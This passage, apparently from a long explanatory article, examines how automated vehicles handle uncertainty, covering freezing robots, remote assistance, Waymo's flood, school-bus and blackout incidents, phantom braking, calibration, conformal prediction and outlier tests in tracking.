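CoPlanner gives every sampled future the same weight. Equal weights would do no harm in the pedestrian example, where slowing is still the best choice at 50%. The small number of samples is a bigger concern, because CoPlanner continues each opening in only three ways, and three random samples would miss an event with a 5% chance about 86% of the time. A planner that averages over likely futures can therefore overlook an unlikely one in which somebody is injured.

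More information about the future helps only if the planner uses it. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several planners the actual future movements of other road users, but the planners did not drive better. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when given the true forecast but avoided her when using its own inaccurate one. The researchers got better results by giving a planner a wider choice of realistic manoeuvres and using the forecasts mainly to check for collisions. This fits the small gain from DriveMind's two-hypothesis version, which also had few manoeuvres to choose from.

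### The freezing robot problem

A planner that has to account for every possibility may have no move that is safe under all of them. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains one cause. The farther ahead a robot forecasts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until those areas together block every path.

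A car on a busy street could face the same difficulty. Suppose people are standing every 10 metres along the sidewalk, one metre from the lane, and can walk 1.4 metres a second in any direction. After three seconds, each could be anywhere within 4.2 metres of where they started, and these areas cover about 8 of every 10 metres of the lane. After four seconds, the areas overlap and block the whole lane. A car that refuses to enter any place where a person might be would not drive down this street, although almost everybody on the sidewalk will stay there. If the car stops, it also blocks the vehicles behind it.

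EnDfuser's timeouts on Longest6 are a milder version of this, and *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that stays in familiar territory when its designers set the penalty for uncertainty too high. DriveMind can also fail this way, but not always. In one test, the car was pulling out of a parking space on a wet road, and the weight on going straight rose to 99% once the vehicle in front moved away.

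One reply is that a planner should weight possibilities by their probability instead of treating them all as certain. Suppose a person at the curb steps out in front of a car once in 10,000 times. With the costs used above, keeping going has an expected cost of 0.1 and slowing costs at least 1, so the car should drive on. If the chance is 1 in 500, keeping going has an expected cost of 2 and the car should slow. This works only if the software can tell such small probabilities apart, so calibration matters much more here than in the original example, where an estimate ten times too low led to the same move.

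Planners can also avoid freezing by allowing for what the car will be able to do later. In the street example, the lane counts as closed because the car is assumed to commit to a four-second path it can't change. A branching planner requires only that the next move leave a safe response, which is how the car in Nyberg and colleagues' simulation keeps moving over the crest. But this doesn't help much when people are very close. Someone one metre from the lane can reach it in about 0.7 seconds. A car that needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared could stop in that time only if it were travelling at about 8 mph or less.

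To drive faster than that, the planner has to rule out some behavior in advance, usually by assuming that people obey traffic rules, which is a reasonable prior on most streets. But a planner that assumed nobody crosses outside a crosswalk would have ruled out what the woman in Tempe did. The planner should drop the assumption as soon as someone starts to break a rule, as the simulated driver in the active inference model does.

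The remaining reply to the freezing problem is that people also act to avoid collisions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen* reports the argument that even a perfect forecast of each person's path won't prevent freezing if the robot ignores how people make room for one another. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes Interactive Gaussian Processes, a method that assumes people and the robot will cooperate to create a path. *Frozone* (2020) doesn't assume cooperation and instead steers the robot away from places where pedestrians are likely to trap it. It is meant only for moderately dense crowds, because freezing is hard to avoid entirely in denser ones without human cooperation.

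Cars can test whether another driver will cooperate. *RACP* (2024) describes a simulation in which a car that needs to change lanes edges towards the gap beside another vehicle and monitors the other driver's response. The planner keeps a probability for each of the driver's possible policies and updates it from the response. When the other driver slows, the car completes the lane change. Waiting in its own lane would not have given the planner this information, but the method is safe only if the car edges over slowly enough to pull back when the other driver hasn't noticed it.

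## The case for slowing, stopping or asking a person

A planner that keeps several interpretations open still has to act if new measurements don't rule any of them out in time. Supporters of caution say the car should then slow down, stop somewhere safe or ask a person about the scene. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally work this way already. When the software is unsure, the car stops and requests remote assistance, meaning advice from a person elsewhere.

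The rule is attractive because it doesn't require the right interpretation. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 7 metres a second needs a quarter of the distance it needs at 14. The slower car also takes longer to reach the ambiguous object, which gives its sensors more time to measure it. With the losses used earlier, even a small chance of a hazard justifies braking. Uber's engineers made the opposite choice when they suppressed braking for one second in the Tempe car.

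But the rule assumes that slowing down makes the bad outcome less likely or less severe, and that the car can safely stay where it stops. Between September 2025 and April 2026, Waymo's cars encountered situations that tested both assumptions.

### What the rules require when a car reaches its limits

The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. A Level 4 system such as Waymo's must manage its own failures and reach a safe stop without a driver, according to the summary in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). SAE calls this stopped state a "minimal risk condition".

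In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add to that concept a minimum standard that a stop must meet before it counts. He writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must take over on request.

For cars that hand control back to a person, the most specific rule is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The car must normally give the person at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop by itself, slowing at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres during those ten seconds and another 163 metres while stopping. The procedure therefore suits limits that the software can detect half a kilometre ahead, such as the end of the motorway, but is far too slow for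 an unidentified shape in the lane. The regulation requires the car to deal with an imminent collision by itself.

A driver assistance system has no such grace period, because its driver is supposed to be ready at every moment. It alerts the driver and then gives up control, which can leave little time to react, as in the glare and fog crashes where the warning came just before impact.

California now requires driverless car companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. From July 2026, a state law also requires them to staff a phone line on which police and firefighters can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

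### How a car puts a question to a person

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question to a human agent, who sees live pictures from its outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. The agent confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider. The software keeps driving or waiting until the answer arrives, and it checks any proposed path against its own measurements before following it.

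Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use such agents. Waymo wrote, in a reply published with Aurora's, that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. Agents answer in seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before they reply. Waymo also wrote that a car may send a question even when it could confidently proceed. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that if nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

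*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises concerns about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The concern is justified when a person steers remotely, as Tesla allows its operators to do at up to 10 mph. When a person only gives advice, latency matters less than the time they need to look and decide. A car moving at 10 metres a second travels 2.5 metres in a quarter of a second, but 50 metres during a five-second answer. Remote assistance therefore can't help when a pedestrian steps off the curb, and Waymo doesn't intend it for avoiding collisions. It is suitable when the car can safely stand still until the answer arrives.

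### Slowing down on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Electrek (2026) mentions another flood incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

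In this case, the software detected the hazard and slowed the car, but that wasn't enough. Slowing for a pedestrian gives the car more time and softens any impact, but a car can float in floodwater at any speed. A watertight car weighing 2,200 kilograms, with an underside of 9 square metres, would float once the water stood 2,200 ÷ (9 × 1,000) ≈ 0.24 metres above the underside, and a current could push it off the road before that. Approaching slowly doesn't reveal much about the depth either, because cameras and lidar register only the surface of muddy water.

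Using invented losses again, suppose that driving into impassable water with somebody on board has a loss of 1,000, stopping short of the water 5 and slowing 1. The expected loss from slowing and then driving in is 1 + 1,000 × p, where p is the chance that the water is impassable. Stopping has a lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 0.4%. Slowing made sense only as preparation for stopping, and the car did not stop.

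Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so any explanation is an inference. Water on a road is nearly always shallow, and a planner with that prior may have tried to cross it gently. Or the software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which fits the second explanation, but the limit would also fit if cars met deep water more often on such roads.

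Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high, and it was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim measure is also a form of caution, since Waymo decides to avoid a road before a car reaches the water. It reduces service somewhat on rainy days, and it depends on Waymo's forecast of which roads will flood.

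### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. The scene is seldom ambiguous, and the Waymo cars that drove past flashing lights had usually recognized it well enough to slow or stop first.

Waymo explained the mechanism in its December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have features that keep them out of the way of priority vehicles. These features had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and moved on to clear the path. A forecast about the bus therefore overrode direct evidence from the bus's lights and stop arm.

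A car stopped for a school bus needs a rule for when to leave, because its software keeps reconsidering. If children take 30 seconds to board and the planner revises its choice ten times a second, it makes 300 choices during the stop. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly releasing the car, the car would leave early at about 3% of buses. That figure is rough because successive errors aren't independent, but a car that has to be right 300 times in a row is more likely to leave early than one that stays until the lights go off and the arm folds in. Waymo's remedy was a partial step toward such a rule, since it stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting.

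Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It finished updating its cars on 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. The district had documented 19 violations by the time Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would do so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district counted five more in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo declined to suspend service and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

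NHTSA's November 2026 recall query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and is meant to establish whether the remedy worked and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That doesn't contradict the agency's finding that most of the violations came after the remedy, because police don't cite every violation and the incidents may have been concentrated in the first months after the update.

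The public can't calculate a rate from this because NHTSA's total is not public and Waymo has not said how many stopped school buses its cars encounter. Without that second number, nobody outside the company can check its comparison with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

### The wrong answer in Austin

In one of the later incidents, a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while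 the arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't yet name a probable cause.

The car was already stopped, as it should have been, when it sent the question. A correct answer would have kept it there, so asking could only make the outcome worse, unless the software was about to drive on anyway.

Bayes' rule shows how much one answer should change the software's estimate. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 95%, and agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. A "no" divides the odds of active signals by 99, from 19 to 1 down to 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of about 16%. There is still a one-in-six chance that the signals are active and children may be crossing, so the car should wait for the lights to go off or get a second opinion. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer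 would have lowered its estimate to 1%, and driving on would have been easier to defend. The NTSB hasn't reported what probability the software held or how it weighed the reply.

Companies told Senator Markey that their software rejects dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on that, and it does, although software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist far more easily than a false statement about a bus, because its own measurements show the cyclist directly. His office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated pictures because of a slow connection, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's exception for foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. The stop arms were still out when the car set off again, so a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown them too.

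As a simple safeguard, the software could accept "yes, stay" at once, since a mistaken "yes" causes a minute's delay, and require a second agent or a change in the car's own measurements before it acts on a "no".

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a human agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that added to the congestion.

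Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area. The cars managed for the first few hours, but around 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest, about 60 cars.

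City sources describe a more serious disruption that evening. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Both sources say more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but they appear to have misread Waymo's count of stops. Only 829 cars were there, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Counting every long stop as a stop at a dark signal gives about 23 for every 100 crossings, so the true rate was lower.

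Staffing explains how requests that are normally rare led to a traffic jam. If each of 3,000 cars independently needs an agent 1% of the time, about 30 requests are open at once, give or take five or six, and 70 agents can easily handle them. In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because many cars need help for the same reason. If a tenth of the 829 cars in the blackout needed an agent at the same moment, those cars alone would occupy 83 agents, while cars elsewhere in the country were still sending their usual requests.

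Once demand exceeds capacity, waiting times grow quickly. If 70 agents need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. At 150 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 55 minutes, about the time between the start of the surge and the suspension, it reaches 550, and a car joining it would wait almost four minutes, even though demand exceeds capacity by only 7%. Smith suspects that some companies also queue requests badly, and noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car at the front of such a jam first can free several behind it.

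Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software in the cars. That is a fair description of the backlog, but the cars' uncertainty also had a cause that Waymo could fix in software. A signal can appear dark because it has no power or because something hides a lit lamp from the cameras. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is normally out, and that the cameras miss a lit signal once in 1,000 times. When the cameras find no light, the chance that the signal is out is about 50%, so it is reasonable for the car to ask a person. If the software takes into account that half of the signals in the district have lost power, the same images imply a 99.9% chance that the signal is out, and the car can proceed as at a four-way stop.

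Waymo's remedy works much like this. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces the number of requests they send. It also has an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. The stored mark is a prior, and it can go out of date. Suppose power returns and only 1% of signals are still out, but the mark stays, and low sun makes the cameras miss 10% of lit signals. The software would put the probability that an apparently dark signal was out at 91%, when the true figure was about 9%. A car could then treat a red light as a four-way stop, which is a worse error than waiting for an agent.

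### Needless braking and the driver behind

Braking on weaker evidence causes more phantom braking, and the best-known case is Tesla's. When NHTSA opened its inquiry in February 2022, it had 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. By May it had 758, or about one for every 550 cars. These counts don't measure how often the cars braked, because one owner could describe repeated braking on a single drive and most drivers never write to a regulator.

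NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, which supports the low penalty for needless braking in the examples here. However, a Tesla driver can cancel phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that, so the same false alarm may last longer.

How dangerous it is depends mostly on how much speed the car gives up. If the driver behind brakes as hard as the car in front, but later, the gap between them shrinks by:

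gap lost = speed given up × reaction time of the driver behind

Suppose two cars travel 30 metres apart at 30 metres a second (67 mph), so the gap between them is one second. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car slows to 20 metres a second for a false alarm, the gap shrinks by 15 metres and the cars don't collide. If it stops completely, they collide, because the gap would have to shrink by 45 metres. Slowing early by a moderate amount is therefore much less dangerous than a full stop in a fast lane. In fog, when a camera-based car has the most reason to slow, many drivers also follow within two seconds and may see its brake lights late.

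Crash rates are limited evidence on whether driving systems should slow or stop when unsure. The IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rarely rear-end others reflects the cars' own braking, not how often drivers behind hit them. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers on 11 types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had significantly fewer injury crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse than people in any type. Rear-end crashes were not among the types with a significant drop in injuries.

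That last result combines crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle with crashes in which another vehicle hit it. In ordinary traffic, drivers hit others and get hit about equally often. If Waymo's cars almost never hit others but get hit as often as anybody else, the combined rate would fall by a little under half, and a drop of that size can fail to reach significance when the crashes are few. The figures are therefore consistent with other drivers hitting Waymo's cars at about the usual rate, and they don't show that caution has caused a large rise in rear-end injuries. Minor bumps could still have become more common, because they rarely appear in police reports.

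To isolate the effect of caution, researchers would need to count, per million miles, how often another vehicle hits an automated car from behind within a few seconds of needless braking. The cars' logs should record both the braking and the collision. Waymo publishes its crash narratives without redaction, but they may not include whether the car had a reason to brake.

### How often a car asks, and where it waits

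All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars request help. Waymo argued that the raw number is not material, since its cars settle most requests themselves. Its other figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how many answers its agents give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 42 million seconds a week, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so there are roughly 10 seconds of agent time per mile. If an answer takes 20 seconds and agents are busy half the time, they give about one answer every four miles, or a million a week.

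The true number could be far lower, because agents also check whether cars are clean or empty, and Waymo may keep many agents idle as a reserve. But even 100,000 answers a week with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 wrong answers a week. Most would cause a detour or a short delay, but a few might send a car past a stopped school bus. Waymo wrote that it measures its agents' accuracy, withdraws their certification after a mistake and requires retraining, but it hasn't published the error rate.

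Even a fast, correct answer from a remote agent doesn't always get the car moved. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away, since Waymo's remote agents don't steer. Waymo has a tool that lets agents move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

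Where a car stops matters as much as the decision to stop. Waiting behind a school bus is safe and legally required. Waiting 20 seconds at an intersection with a dark traffic signal is ordinary caution, but waiting there for five minutes blocks other traffic, including ambulances. The car's software could raise the penalty for standing still as the wait grows, so that the car looks for a place to pull over before it becomes an obstacle. The car could also send its question to a person while still approaching the intersection, if it detects the dark signal from far enough away.

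At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic during the blackout and how many agents it has for each car on the road. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say. Waymo sends California data on its long stops every quarter but claims the data are confidential, and it released the blackout count as an exception. If the state published the length and location of each stop, cities could compare the delays with the crashes that stopping may have prevented.

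## Whether a system can tell that it is guessing

A planner can account for a 17% chance of a pedestrian only if the perception software reports that chance. The system also needs such estimates to consider several interpretations at once, or to slow down or ask a person for help when it is unsure. If the software assigns 99% to a wrong interpretation, the planner gives the others almost no weight, and a car designed to stop when unsure keeps driving.

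Perception software can fail to different degrees on an ambiguous shape at the curb. If it outputs 55% pedestrian and 45% post, the planner receives that uncertainty. If it labels a person as a post with 99% confidence, nothing in the output distinguishes this error from the thousands of posts it labels correctly. If it doesn't detect the shape, it outputs no confidence score for it.

### Confidence that matches the error rate

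Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of its detections with a confidence of 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort detections into bins by stated confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share that was correct, and average the gaps:

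calibration error = Σ (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 600 detections have a confidence of 95% and 540 of them (90%) are correct, while 400 have a confidence of 60% and 200 of them (50%) are correct. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by each group's share of detections, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

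Poor conditions can widen the gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that this gap grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night for DETR, a detector built on the transformer, the network design behind language models. The simpler YOLO detectors had a consistently small gap. DETR's confidence was already a poor guide in clear weather, so the choice of detector mattered more than the conditions did.

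Engineers can correct a detector's confidence after training by fitting a curve that maps its stated confidence to its observed accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a test on street images with artificial fog, in which such a correction cut a related calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. The fog still made the detector worse at locating objects, because correcting its confidence doesn't recover what the fog hid.

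A low calibration error is also limited evidence that a system can tell when it is guessing. A detector that assigned 50% to everything and was right half the time would have a calibration error of zero. Errors in small probabilities barely affect the measure, yet these probabilities matter most for braking. If the software reports 0.05% for a hazard whose true chance is 0.5%, the error is less than half a percentage point, but the reported chance is below the 0.1% braking threshold used earlier for a driverless car and the true chance is above it. Small probabilities are hard to check because 10,000 cases correctly assigned 0.1% would include only about ten hazards.

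### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately, often on the same data from different random starting points. The software runs them all on one input and measures how far their outputs spread. Suppose five networks put the chance of a pedestrian at 90%, 10%, 80%, 20% and 50%. The average is 50%, the same as if all five had output 50%. But the wide spread suggests that the training examples were not enough to determine how to interpret such a scene, so the developers need more of them, whereas five outputs of 50% suggest that the sensor data fit both interpretations, so the car needs a better view.

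Running several networks takes extra computing time, so Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, look for a method that needs only one. Networks that learned from the same pictures also tend to share their mistakes. Taylor and colleagues list an earlier comparison on everyday photographs in which an ensemble's ranges contained the true position of an object's box only 21% of the time, against a target of 90%.

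### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach is to check whether the current input resembles the training data. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists. The software can measure how far the current list is from those of the nearest training examples and raise an alarm when the distance is large. Engineers have applied this method to whole scenes, and to individual pixels so that a cow or a fallen mattress stands out from the road around it.

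The best methods for detecting unfamiliar objects do well in tests. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images with unusual objects. When set to catch 95% of the pixels on those objects, the leading method, OodDINO, wrongly flagged 2.1% of the other pixels, while the paper's own method, which needs no extra training, wrongly flagged 62%. Sixty images are too few to show how often an alarm would sound in a day's driving. On a camera with two million pixels, even a 2.1% error rate means about 42,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image, though software can discard many of them if they are scattered.

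Training can also shape what a detector treats as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that learns from objects cut out of ordinary photographs and pasted at random into street scenes. Pasted objects differ from their surroundings more obviously than real ones do, so a detector could learn to spot signs of pasting.

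A system can also read unfamiliar input correctly and misread familiar input. A car painted like a zebra is unusual but easy to avoid. The pickup that Waymo's cars hit in Phoenix was an ordinary pickup behind an ordinary tow truck. Only the arrangement was odd, so a detector that scores each pixel or object separately could fail to flag anything unusual. Ambiguous input can be familiar too, because every driving data set contains many distant dark shapes that might be people.

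### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of labels, and guarantees how often that range or set contains the true answer. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled frames that the network didn't train on. They measure the error in the network's distance estimate for each frame and sort the errors. If the 90th smallest is 1.2 metres, the software reports every new distance as the network's estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres.

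The range contains the true distance at least 90% of the time, however bad the network is, though a worse network gets a wider range. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new frame and the 99 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors.

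Ries and colleagues applied the method to three sets of driving images. A box around an object has four edges, and 90% coverage for each edge guarantees only 60% for the whole box, since the four errors may fall on different boxes. In practice, the ranges contained 69% to 75% of boxes. The ranges fitted the objects more closely when the software widened or narrowed them according to the network's estimate of how noisy each input was. The gain was largest on CODA, a set of unusual road scenes, where the average overlap between the outer edge of the range and the true box rose from 45% to 51%. However, the team calibrated the ranges on other CODA images, and a company whose cars meet an unfamiliar kind of fog would have no labelled images of it to calibrate on.

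Weather breaks exchangeability because a car in fog will probably stay in fog for a while, so its frames come from a different mix than the calibration set. The 90% is also an average across all frames. If 95% of frames are clear and the range contains the true value in 92% of those, it could contain it in only 52% of foggy frames and still reach 90% overall.

Taylor and colleagues set a detector's confidence threshold, below which it discards a possible object, so that on average it would miss at most 20% of objects. They tested it on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate below 20% in every kind of weather, but with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the BDD100K data set, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects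 at night. Restoring the 20% limit led to 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far more than a planner could brake for.

The separate thresholds also need a label for the current weather, and the team's camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog. The team instead proposes keeping a possible object whenever its estimated probability of being real is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a developer will accept to avoid one miss. With λ at 1,000, the threshold is the familiar one of about 0.1%. This rule needs no weather label, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimated probabilities.

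Outside the calibrated conditions, coverage can fall below its target or exceed it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) found that coverage fell short of its 90% target in nearly all cases, even with a variant meant to tolerate some change. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated forecasts on vehicles moving below 5 metres a second, tested them on faster ones and got 99.8% coverage. Fast vehicles mostly drive straight, so the predicted ranges were wider than necessary.

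### When a measurement contradicts the forecast

Tracking software has a way to detect a wrong interpretation without any knowledge of the training data. It already forecasts where each object will be at the next scan, so it can compare the forecast with the measurement. The test divides the squared difference by the variance that the software expects, which combines the uncertainty of the forecast with the noise of the sensor:

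squared normalised error = (measurement − forecast)² ÷ variance

Suppose the software forecasts a car 20.0 metres ahead, the sensor measures 17.0 metres, and the expected standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 metres. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives 3² ÷ 0.5² = 36. If the software's assumptions are right and the errors follow a bell curve, this result stays below 6.6 in 99% of scans, and a difference of six standard deviations, as here, occurs about twice in a billion scans. At least one assumption is almost certainly wrong, but the test doesn't identify which. The sensor may have picked up a stray reflection, the measurement may belong to another object, the assumed noise may be too small, or the car ahead may have braked hard.

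Many trackers discard such a measurement as an outlier. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), which locates moving devices by radio, rejects everything beyond the 99% limit. This protects the estimate from stray reflections, but if the car ahead has really braked, the software discards the evidence of braking and keeps the forecast of 20 metres. The next measurement will differ from the forecast even more, so the software will probably discard that too. In *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026), a drone tracker that finds no acceptable measurement runs on its forecast alone, then restarts the track from the next valid cluster of points after a set number of misses. A car travelling at 20 metres a second would cover 10 metres during half a second of running on the forecast alone.

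Discarding measurements also makes the software overconfident. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that the accepted measurements look less noisy than the sensor is, because the software has removed the largest errors. By the paper's formula, a limit set to accept 99% of valid measurements of a single distance leaves about 92% of the true variance, and a 95% limit leaves about 76%. If the software then tunes its noise estimate to the accepted measurements, it narrows the limit and rejects more valid ones. The effect is modest at 99% if the forecasts are accurate, but if a forecast is wrong, discarding can hide the error, because a log of accepted measurements will look normal.

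Another option is to keep the measurement but give it less weight. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) multiplies the assumed variance of the sensor noise by the ratio of the result to the limit, here 36 ÷ 6.6, or about 5.4. Suppose the 0.5 metres combines a forecast error of 0.4 and a sensor error of 0.3. An ordinary update would then put the car at 18.1 metres, and the reduced-weight update would put it at 19.3. Both estimates are poor, because the car is probably near 17 metres or near 20, and rarely in between.

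When a measurement disagrees with the forecast position of the car ahead, a driving system should keep both positions as separate interpretations until the next scan. Suppose stray readings occur once in 100 scans and sudden braking once in 1,000. After one surprising measurement, the chance that the car ahead has braked is about 9%, which is enough to justify slowing down, even with an attentive driver. If a second measurement agrees with the first, the chance rises to about 91%, or less if stray readings tend to last for several scans. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a rule that moves a robot from "healthy" to "suspect" and then to "fault" as surprises continue. A car could slow at "suspect" and stop relying on the forecast at "fault".

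The test can miss a slow departure from the forecast. The woman in Tempe walked at about 1.8 metres a second. If the software had forecast that she would stay where she was, a scan a tenth of a second later would differ from the forecast by 18 centimetres and give a result of 0.13, using the same 0.5 metres. After a full second, the difference would be 1.8 metres and the result 13. The software must keep older positions to make the longer comparison, and Uber's software discarded them whenever an object's label changed.

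### Objects that never reach the list

Most of these methods examine something that the software has already detected, so a monitor must look elsewhere for signs of a missed object.

Detectors often miss objects in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and colleagues cite a test in which a detector trained on one set of street images and run on another missed 58% of objects, while only 13% of its detections were wrong. A planner that receives this output can trust most of the detections, but it can't assume that an area with no detections is empty.

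Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a small network to predict, from the internal activity of a lidar detector, whether the detector was missing a road user in the corridor ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, and the detector had missed at least one road user in 15% of them. A common score for such monitors is the chance that a frame with a miss gets a higher alarm value than a frame without one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The detector's own confidence scored 0.44, worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain more objects to miss and more objects that the detector is sure of. TRIM scored 0.69 with one frame and 0.70 with several.

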